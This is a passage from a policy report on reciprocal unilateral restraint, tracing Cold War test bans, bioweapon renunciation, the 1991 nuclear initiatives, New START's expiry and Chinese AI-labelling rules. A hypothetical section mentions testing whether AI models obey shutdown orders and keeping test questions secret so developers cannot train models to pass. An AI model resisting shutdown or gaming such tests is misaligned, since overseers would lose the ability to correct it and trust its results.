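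The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz raised related doubts in the 1960s. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, he argued that supporters of such steps underestimated how irrationally officials behave under stress. He added that conciliation might increase fear at home, for instance among factory workers whose jobs depended on military production. He saw the Cold War as a conflict of national interests that a change of attitude would not remove.

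His last point limits what GRIT can do but doesn't refute the proposal. Rivals with opposed interests can still face a stag hunt over a particular danger, and GRIT may then help by reducing suspicion. But if one rival would prefer to exploit the other's restraint, better communication will not help.

The survey results apply more directly, because leaders do face public opinion. But they show what the public might tolerate, not what a government would choose. Quek and Yeung asked Chinese respondents about their country and avoided mentioning its leaders because the subject is politically sensitive. Respondents may still have felt some pressure to approve.

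There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Osgood acknowledged in 1983 that most GRIT-like moves between governments had been tentative and isolated. He made an exception for Kennedy's steps in 1963, although Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly.

### Does GRIT invite exploitation?

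Critics worry that a state which keeps making concessions gives its rival no reason to respond. Whether the rival has a reason depends on how the steps grow. Suppose, for illustration, that for each unit of a step's size, the side taking it loses 1 point and the other side gains 3. The initiator starts with a step of size 1 and doubles the next step each time the rival matches one. A rival that ignores every step gains 3 points a round, or 9 over three rounds. If it matches every step instead, it gains only 2 points in the first round, but 4 in the second and 8 in the third, for a total of 14.

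The promise of larger steps therefore gives the rival a reason to cooperate. If the steps never grew, the rival would get 3 points a round by ignoring them and only 2 by cooperating.

But no government can enlarge its concessions forever. Suppose the steps stop growing at size 4. A rival that keeps matching them gets 8 points a round. If the rival stops matching them and the initiator continues at the same size, as Osgood's rule, read literally, would require, the rival gets 12. Bidgood cites a similar objection from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, who points out that GRIT has no mechanism of its own to keep the parties trustworthy as the stakes and the temptation rise.

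Osgood's defence was that GRIT limits how much the initiator can lose. Before announcing a step, the initiator must judge from the rival's past responses that it can risk that step without a promise in return. Spreading the steps across different fields prevents losses from accumulating in one place, and the forces the initiator keeps deter an attack. Osgood conceded that GRIT was risky, but argued that "the risk comes in small packages" and that leaving tensions high was risky too. According to Bidgood, Osgood's 1980 version of the rules put much more emphasis than the original on protecting the initiator if the other side defected.

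These limits keep the initiator's losses from exploitation tolerable, but the other side can still gain by exploiting it. An initiator could address this by continuing its smallest steps unconditionally while reserving the right to reverse larger ones. The 1995 experiment found no benefit from adding tit-for-tat, but its participants had far less to gain from betraying a partner than a government might. When a breach could bring a lasting advantage, making the larger steps conditional seems prudent.

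### An invented example: publishing test protocols

As a hypothetical example, the United States could use GRIT to encourage better testing for loss of control. Washington would first announce a policy of reducing shared dangers from AI through steps that other countries could copy. It would then announce that in 60 days it would publish detailed instructions for testing whether an AI model obeys an order to shut down. It would invite China to respond in whatever way China thought useful.

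On the sixtieth day Washington would publish the protocol, even if Beijing had dismissed the plan as propaganda. The next step might be in another field, such as publishing a method for checking whether labels on AI-generated video survive editing. If China did nothing, Washington would publish a few more documents of similar sensitivity. If China published a protocol of its own, Washington could release the results of its tests on one American model and later invite Chinese specialists to repeat them.

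In this case, retaining the ability to retaliate would mean keeping the capabilities that protect the country if China does not respond. Washington would not hand over any models or stop developing new ones. It would also keep some test questions secret, partly so that developers could not train their models to pass. Publication cannot be reversed, so the government would have to choose documents whose release it could accept even if China never responded.

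Chinese researchers could test the protocol on publicly available models, but they could not tell whether American testers also used it on unreleased ones. The first step would also reveal little about American intentions, since a government racing for dominance could easily publish the same document. The document would be useful mainly as a model to copy.

If Beijing published a protocol three months later, Washington could not be sure whether Beijing was reciprocating or carrying out an existing plan. A Chinese announcement that mentioned the American step would be some evidence of reciprocity. Stronger evidence would be a continuing pattern in which each government's steps followed the other's, especially if one side paused and the other then did the same.

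## American and Soviet restraint from 1958 to 1964

On 31 March 1958, four years before Osgood published his plan, the Soviet Union took a unilateral step of the kind he would propose. It announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and appealed to the United States and Britain to do the same. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958, and the radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world.

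### The moratorium that failed

The Soviet halt required little sacrifice at first, because Moscow had finished its largest test series only days earlier, but it put Washington under heavy political pressure. President Dwight Eisenhower first agreed with the British and Soviet leaders to ask scientists whether a test ban could work. Meeting in Geneva that summer, the scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the finding, especially because the Soviet experts agreed with it. On the same day, 22 August, he offered to stop testing for a year from the start of test-ban talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed.

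All three countries then hurried to test in September and October, before the talks opened on 31 October. The original Soviet halt had lasted about six months, and neither Western power had stopped testing during it.

The joint pause also began badly. Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union was still testing at a second site after the talks had opened. His offer to pause testing was conditional, so he could have resumed American tests, and strict tit-for-tat might have ended the moratorium within weeks. He held off, the Soviet tests soon stopped, and the moratorium lasted until September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

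The two governments described their commitments differently. As the American promise ran out at the end of 1959, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. That August, Moscow had said it would not test again unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, so Moscow could argue that its condition no longer held. The pause nevertheless lasted 20 months after the American promise expired.

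Negotiators meanwhile tried to turn the pause into a treaty, and mostly argued about inspection. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev strongly opposed this, and later wrote that if the Soviet Union had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The two sides came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960, when only the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests remained open. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

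On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. American intelligence learned of the announcement beforehand, but the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* suggests that the warning gave the White House little more than time to draft a reply, which it issued two hours later. The two governments were then in a crisis over West Berlin, and Khrushchev was under pressure from his military to test. In October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that American officials estimated at 50 megatons. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. In 1961 and 1962 the two sides tested more than 200 weapons.

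Washington knew about the 1961 breach because Moscow announced it about two days in advance, but the Soviet Union still gained a head start of more than half a year in atmospheric testing. With a treaty, Washington would probably have had more warning, since the one that the three powers signed in 1963 requires three months' notice of withdrawal. However, Khrushchev might not have respected such a clause in the middle of the Berlin crisis.

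### From Kennedy's speech to the treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both sides more reason to try again for a test ban. By the end of the year Khrushchev seemed willing to allow two or three inspections a year. American officials wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy would have considered as few as five. The negotiators also could not agree on how inspections would work. A ban on all but underground tests would have avoided the dispute, but Khrushchev rejected that out of hand until late spring 1963.

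On 10 June, Kennedy (1963) promised in *American University Commencement* that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The pledge did not interrupt any testing, because the last American atmospheric series had ended the previous November. Kennedy also announced in the speech, as the JFK Library notes, that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold test-ban talks. Secret messages between the three leaders had led to the agreement.

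Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The table lists the moves that followed and how each came about.

| Date | Move | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 June 1963 | The three leaders agree to hold talks in Moscow | Negotiated in private |
| 10 June | Kennedy pledges not to test in the atmosphere if others do not | Unilateral and conditional |
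| 15 June | Khrushchev welcomes the speech and says he has halted production of strategic bombers | Presented as reciprocation |
| 20 June | The two governments sign an agreement on a direct communications link, the "hotline" | Negotiated; Moscow had accepted the idea in April |
| 2 July | Khrushchev publicly accepts a ban that leaves out underground tests | A concession before the talks, possibly in response to the speech |
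| 5 August | The three powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty | Negotiated and binding |
| October | Both superpowers support a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in space | A joint political statement |
| 8 January 1964 | President Lyndon Johnson cuts production of nuclear material and challenges Moscow to follow | Unilateral |
| 20 April 1964 | Washington and Moscow announce cuts in production | Reciprocated, after private consultation |

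The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Both superpowers permanently stopped atmospheric testing, but France and China never signed and continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

The treaty lasted decades longer than the informal moratorium, but it also restricted less. The moratorium had required both sides to stop all testing, while the treaty let them continue underground, where testing became routine. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty only on conditions about further tests and better monitoring. Each government therefore had much less to gain from breaking the treaty than it had from ending the moratorium. The treaty did not lead to a wider ban. According to an official history at the LBJ Library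 (2025), Moscow withdrew its offer of two or three inspections after the signing and maintained that a complete ban needed none.

### The announcements of April 1964

Johnson turned next to fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that make a nuclear weapon explode. In his State of the Union message on 8 January 1964, he ordered a 25 per cent cut in enriched uranium output and the closure of four plutonium reactors, as Merriman Smith reported in *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output* (1964). Later that month, Johnson offered to close more plants if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides".

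The Soviet government did not want inspections. When Johnson suggested privately in February that the United States might accept inspection of closed plants, Khrushchev did not address the point in his reply. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. On 9 March Johnson proposed a joint announcement instead, and waited more than a month for an answer.

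Khrushchev gave a qualified yes in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*. He agreed to make a declaration on the same day as the Americans and said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors. He gave no figure for enriched uranium because he intended to base the Soviet cut on NATO's total production and knew nothing about France's plans.

On 20 April Johnson announced a further reduction in fissile material production over four years. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech, all his cuts together would reduce plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent. Khrushchev made his statement in Moscow. The British government told Parliament the next day that it was already phasing out military plutonium production, and claimed to have made cuts before anyone else.

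In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1964), Lord Henderson pointed out that the decisions were unilateral, that any government could reverse them, and that there was no provision for inspection. The Soviet promise on uranium was especially hard to verify because outsiders did not know how much Moscow was producing or how much it planned to cut. A halt in building large reactors would have been easier to observe, but it would not have reduced the output of existing ones.

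The leaders again described the same arrangement differently. In *The President's News Conference*, Johnson (1964) said the announcements were not "a new international agreement or contract of any sort" and called them "restraint by mutual example". Khrushchev had written privately of an agreement in principle on parallel actions, though he admitted that it was not a disarmament measure. In this report's terms, the arrangement was unilateral restraint that the two governments coordinated explicitly rather than tacitly and announced in separate political statements.

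Moscow probably had little influence on the American cuts. Johnson described the material as unneeded, and Henderson had read that Washington expected to save £11 million a year by 1968. The Soviet government had more reason to keep producing. In February its chief disarmament negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, had refused a complete halt, arguing that the Americans had been making these materials for five years longer. If Moscow really did cancel two reactors that it would otherwise have finished, it gave up more than Washington did.

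In the same message, Khrushchev tried to extend the method to troops, offering to reduce Soviet forces in East Germany if Johnson withdrew some of the American troops permanently stationed in West Germany. Johnson wanted to turn the cuts into a treaty ending production for weapons. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, recalled in an interview for the LBJ Library (1968) that the United States offered to negotiate one at the same time as the April announcement, which he described as "almost atmospheric".

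In June the American delegation in Geneva proposed a way to verify such a treaty. Inspectors would measure the electricity and uranium going into enrichment plants from outside the plants, visit reactors, and have complete access to plutonium separation plants. They could also make a limited number of visits to suspected secret sites. Burr (2010, *We can't go on the way we are*) explains that Moscow was unwilling to stop production until its stockpile had caught up. By the end of the decade it was catching up quickly, and American officials lost interest because a halt would no longer preserve much of their lead. The United States announced in 1992 that it had stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and the other four major nuclear states stopped during the 1990s, still without a treaty.

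### Did one side's restraint cause the other's?

In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) treated the events of 1963 as a real-world test of a theory close to Osgood's. He argued that symbolic, unilateral gestures can reduce tension between rivals enough for them to negotiate on substantive issues. Kennedy made the first gesture with his speech and pledge, and Khrushchev responded with praise and his announcement about bombers. Further gestures and then formal agreements followed. Etzioni thought this pattern supported the theory, although most of the early steps barely changed either side's military strength.

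An article from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further and claims that Kennedy's testing halt led directly to the treaty. It also criticizes Etzioni for leaving out the steps under Johnson, which it describes as continuing the same strategy.

The timing gives this reading some support. Khrushchev was still refusing a limited ban weeks before the speech, and he accepted one three weeks after it. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, also date a period of restraint in Soviet propaganda from June to October 1963, after a harder line in the spring. But they find that the line hardened again from October 1963 to April 1964, while Moscow was considering the fissile-material cuts. Friendlier language and restraint in weapons production evidently did not depend closely on each other.

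Several other explanations fit the same dates. The missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before Kennedy's speech, and it may have prompted both the speech and Khrushchev's reply. If so, the two men would have been responding to a shared danger more than to each other. But the crisis doesn't explain everything, because Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban for months afterwards.

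Years of negotiation had also made the 1963 agreements much easier to reach. The United States had proposed a test ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the delegations already knew the idea when they took it up in July 1963. Diplomats had also agreed to the hotline in principle before Kennedy spoke. A state that tried GRIT without a ready-made agreement might get a warm response but no formal commitment.

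The ability to detect tests explains the treaty's scope better than its timing. Air sampling could reveal atmospheric tests without inspectors, so neither side had to take that part of a test ban on trust. But the Geneva scientists had established this in 1958, so something else must have changed by 1963. One candidate is Soviet relations with China. Khrushchev was quarrelling bitterly with Beijing, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate the Chinese. That motive would have existed whatever Kennedy said at American University.

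A different objection is that the gestures did little to slow the arms build-up. After announcing new spending on chemicals and irrigation, Khrushchev said it would not affect defence because the rockets were already in place. The CIA expected his economic plans to slow the growth of Soviet military spending, but not necessarily to reduce it. The Soviet stockpile of fissile material kept growing after April 1964, and both countries kept testing underground. This does not refute Etzioni's theory, which is mainly about tension, but it does mean that relations improved without much change in what either side was building.

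The public record of 1963 is not enough to separate these causes. Kennedy made his pledge, announced talks and changed his tone in a single speech, and there is no way to observe what the Soviet Union would have done without it. At most, the sequence of events supports the conclusion that the speech helped bring about a Soviet concession that other pressures had made possible.

The private letters of 1964 are better evidence of influence, though over a smaller matter, the announcement of Soviet cuts. In them, Johnson asked for a parallel statement and Khrushchev agreed to make one on the date Johnson had chosen. The request clearly affected when Moscow announced its cuts, and probably whether it announced them at all. Only Soviet planning records could show whether Moscow would have built the two reactors without the request.

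## Biological weapons after 1969 and tactical nuclear weapons after 1991

Outsiders could barely verify the production cuts of 1964 or the two larger acts of restraint that followed. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a weapon, and a nuclear artillery shell fits in an ordinary truck. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty promising to do the same but secretly built more. When President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, Moscow responded with similar pledges within eight days and seems to have carried out most of them.

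### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. The American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists two types of lethal agent, three types of incapacitating agent and two anti-crop weapons in the arsenal.

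Pressure for a review came partly from Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who asked for one in the spring of 1969, according to the document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In his written announcement, the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon complained that there had been no such review in over 15 years and that the programmes lacked direction.

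Nixon's main stated reason for renouncing biological weapons was that their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. Their spread depends on the wind, they take days to work, and a contagious agent can reach the side that released it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so officials thought biological weapons would add little. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. None of these reasons depended on what Moscow did, so Washington saw restraint as the better choice whether or not the Soviets reciprocated.

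The renunciation also protected programmes that Nixon wanted to keep. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), he ordered officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. He could then give up biological weapons and still keep chemical ones for retaliation. The order also allowed defensive research to continue, including any work on offensive techniques needed to design defences. That exception was reasonable, but it meant a Soviet observer who learned of work on anthrax could not be sure whether it was meant for defence or attack.

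Nixon's announcement did not settle whether the ban covered toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so the Army could argue that they were chemicals. But making them in quantity meant growing bacteria, and a country that kept factories for that purpose would have had trouble persuading anyone that it had given up germ warfare. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, however they were made. The broader limit was also simpler, and therefore preferable under Schelling's argument about unwritten limits.

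Over the next three years the United States destroyed what it believed was its whole stockpile. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of the president's order. The quantity was tiny by military standards, but a rival had little hope of finding toxin that the president had missed in his own government.

### A treaty that Moscow broke from the start

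Nixon hoped other countries would follow the United States. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he backed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported, and spoke of the examples the United States was setting.

Soviet diplomats had insisted that any such treaty also cover chemical weapons, but they dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins, except in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The lack of safeguards did the United States little harm in the short run, because it had already disarmed and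 the treaty required nothing more of it.

The Soviet Union meanwhile expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that hid military work, and by the 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. The American example probably helped to change the Soviet negotiating position, but it did not stop the weapons work.

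In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. The convention took effect in 1975, so detection took about 14 years if Pasechnik's account counts as the discovery, and 17 if Yeltsin's admission does.

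Some of the people who ran the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, said he had thought so until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing in use. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that Washington had added to Soviet suspicion by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he was right, American intelligence undid much of the reassurance that Nixon's announcement might have given. The suspicion may not have been decisive, since the programme had military and bureaucratic supporters who would have wanted it anyway.

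Inspections might have shortened the delay, but governments have never agreed on how to conduct them. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits lapsed within a few years without inspectors gaining access to Russia's military laboratories, and the US State Department continues to accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention. It argued that inspectors would expose American biodefence work and company secrets without catching determined cheats, another example of the transparency–security trade-off.

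The convention has still been useful. It gave Western governments a legal standard to hold Yeltsin to, and it binds more than 180 states, most of which never had a biological weapons programme. But it did not stop the Soviet Union, the rival whose conduct worried Washington most, from continuing its programme.

The Reagan administration accused Moscow of violating the convention and spent more on biological defence, but it did not rebuild the American offensive programme, and no later president did so after Yeltsin's admission. This is better evidence of Washington's motives than Nixon's speech, because it shows that officials still preferred restraint when they believed the other side was cheating. Their preference depended on nuclear deterrence. They could tolerate a long delay in detecting violations because they did not think a hidden stock of germs would give Moscow a decisive advantage.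 This calculation left out the risk to people living near a Soviet plant or within range of a Soviet attack.

### The exchange of 1991

Bush's offer concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for short-range use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched ones, roughly 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, replied with promises of his own on 5 October, and Yeltsin added to them on 29 January 1992.

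| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all | Confirms, and says production has stopped |
| Nuclear land mines | None left | Destroy all | Confirms, and says production has stopped |
| Tactical weapons on ships and submarines | Bring ashore; destroy many and store the rest | Bring ashore; destroy some and store the rest | Destroy a third |
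| Warheads for air-defence missiles | None left | Withdraw to storage; destroy some | Destroy half |
| Tactical weapons for aircraft | Keep those of the air force | Store them if Washington does too | Destroy half |
| Long-range bombers | End the alert | End the alert | Stop building the Tu-160 and Tu-95MS |
| Long-range land-based missiles | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert | No new step |

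Bush had made further cuts the night before Yeltsin spoke. He limited the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft, cancelled a new small missile and stopped making warheads for submarine-launched missiles.

The two governments moved much faster than treaty negotiators. START I, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate and came into force only in December 1994. The last Soviet tactical warheads outside Russia had reached Russian territory by May 1992, and Bush reported that July that the American withdrawal was complete. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's reply, so a treaty on tactical weapons would probably have lost one of its parties before negotiators finished drafting it. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, recommend reciprocal unilateral restraint when formal talks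 are stuck, because a president can use it without asking the legislature.

Bidgood treats Bush's announcement, like Kennedy's steps in 1963, as an example of GRIT. It was public, unilateral and open to reciprocation, as in Osgood's plan. But Osgood wanted the first steps to be small, and Bush began by giving up whole classes of weapons. He could do this because few of them still had much military use. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and most of the ground-launched weapons in Europe would have landed on a newly reunited Germany or on countries that had just left the Soviet bloc.

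There is good evidence that Bush's step influenced Gorbachev's. The Soviet list follows the American one class by class, and Gorbachev read out his measures to Bush by telephone on 5 October, according to transcripts described in History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Bush had also telephoned Gorbachev before his own speech. But the National Security Archive (2016), which published the transcripts, points out that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, so the American announcement gave Gorbachev a chance to do something he already wanted to do.

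### Why Moscow answered

In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup held Gorbachev prisoner for three days, and he lost access to the equipment a Soviet president would use to authorise a nuclear strike. The republics were declaring independence, and tactical warheads were spread across several of them. These warheads were small and portable, and they were kept closer to ordinary troops than long-range missiles were. Officials in Washington and Moscow feared that a breakaway government, a mutinous unit or thieves might get hold of some.

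Moscow therefore had its own reasons to gather in the weapons, and it could also no longer afford to guard and maintain so many. The American offer made the withdrawal easier. Soviet commanders who might have resisted a one-sided withdrawal could see the Americans making a similar one, and the republics could hand over their warheads as part of a mutual reduction.

The same weakness made people doubt that Gorbachev could deliver. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) calculated that keeping his promises would mean destroying almost 75 per cent of the Soviet tactical stockpile, but questioned whether he could do it and expected him to ask for American help. Congress agreed to help in late 1991, allowing the government to spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons.

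Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how far it kept the promises. The promises set no starting figure and gave neither side a right to inspect, and estimates of the 1991 stockpile range from about 15,000 warheads to more than 20,000. Russian officials have said they cut the stockpile by three-quarters. American estimates of what remains mostly fall between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads, which would mean an even larger cut, although some of those warheads were made long after 1991. The sharpest dispute is about ground-launched weapons. Moscow promised to destroy all of them, but American officials have said since the 2000s that it still has warheads for its army's short-range missiles. Russia replies that the initiatives were goodwill gestures, not legal obligations.

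A treaty could have settled what counted as a breach and might have required data exchanges, but it would have been much harder to verify, because neither country had ever let the other watch it take a warhead apart. The initiatives' large reductions on both sides have lasted more than thirty years without a treaty. However, Russia has since modernised its tactical forces and announced in 2023 that it had moved some warheads to Belarus, and the United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

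### How far the likeness to AI goes

In 1991 Washington wanted Moscow to keep tighter control of its warheads, because a missing one could have exploded anywhere. The United States and China are in a similar position with AI, since each gains if the other's companies guard their models well. American funding for Soviet storage sites suggests that practical help can achieve more than threats when the rival already wants to fix the problem.

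The remedy is harder to apply to AI. A warhead's owner can count it, put it on a train and lock it up, but an AI model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Better security would make theft less likely but would only partly address loss of control, because companies build AI systems for people to use, whereas a locked-up warhead does nothing.

The two sides also gave up weapons they no longer valued much. The AI models most likely to cause a loss of control are probably among the most capable, which governments and companies most want to keep. The precedent therefore supports rules on guarding and testing models more strongly than a decision not to build them. Governments would also have to act through private companies, whereas Bush and Gorbachev could give orders to their armed forces.

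Relations between the rivals are different too. The Cold War was ending in 1991, and Washington no longer expected a Soviet attack in Europe. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, argues that the superpowers had been willing to reassure each other even earlier because they had reached rough military parity, the Cuban missile crisis had scared them, and both saw Mao's China as a possible threat. She finds none of these conditions in US–China relations, but still thinks reassurance is possible if one side, typically the stronger, begins with steps that require little sacrifice and suit its own priorities. She does not count an American attempt to negotiate limits on military AI among these steps. She rates it as very difficult politically for Washington because it would cut against years of export controls on China.

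A scare like the 1991 coup attempt might change this. But Gorbachev already had a plan for the weapons he feared losing control of, and it is not clear that either government has an equivalent plan for AI.

### After New START

The most recent attempt at mutual restraint began when the New START treaty was about to expire. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the treaty and sent inspectors to each other's bases.

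Most of that had stopped before the treaty ended. The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Russia also stopped sending data. For the treaty's last three years, each side had to rely largely on the other's word and on what it could observe from outside.

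On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did too. Unlike a step under GRIT, the offer was conditional. Russia would have given up little, and Putin did not propose to bring back inspections. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, President Donald Trump never formally responded. When the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, he called it a bad deal that Russia was "grossly" violating and asked for a new and better one.

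American officials had two more specific objections. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He pointed to China's growing arsenal, which experts expect to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and to Russia's tactical weapons. The 1991 initiatives quickly removed thousands of tactical warheads but set no binding limit on the rest, and 34 years later Washington cited the remaining weapons as a reason to refuse a different limit. China will not negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

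Moscow then declared that both sides were free to choose their next steps, though it promised to act responsibly. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Neither government published such a deal, but they agreed to reopen a high-level military channel that had been closed since 2021.

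The six months passed without visible progress. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the Americans wanted to be free to use their "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning the warheads they hold in reserve. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Osgood would have told an initiator to persist, but Putin's offer had always depended on an American answer.

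In November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the text would not force countries to comply.

Either country could still be keeping to the old limits, but the other would have trouble confirming it. Each can use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, and both have spare warheads they could load. Experts estimate that each country deploys about 1,700 warheads, but this does not prove a breach, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Experts cited by Reuters thought each side could add hundreds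 of warheads within a couple of years. The lost notifications and inspections would have helped show whether either had started.

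## Rules on synthetic media

Synthetic media is one of the easier areas in which to see what a rival's rules achieve, because anyone can make a video with a Chinese or American AI service and check whether it carries a label. China's national rules require labels on AI-generated content. In the United States, the main labelling law is California's, while a federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent.

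### What China requires

China's rules began with the Cyberspace Administration of China's deep synthesis provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023 and apply to services provided within mainland China. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for generating or altering text, images, sound and video with AI and similar techniques. More detailed measures followed on 1 September 2025 and are available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

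The measures require AI-made content to carry a hidden label in its file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the file. Content that might mislead viewers must also carry a visible label identifying it as AI-made. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, gives the specifications. A video must open with a written notice at the edge or in a corner of the frame. The notice must last at least two seconds, and its text must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the frame's shorter side, or 54 pixels in an ordinary high-definition video. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

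The metadata must include a field called "AIGC", for AI-generated content, with the name or code of the company that made the file and a unique number. Companies may also add an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, but the standard does not require one.

A platform must check the metadata of what users post. If it finds the hidden label, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. In each case, the platform adds its name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

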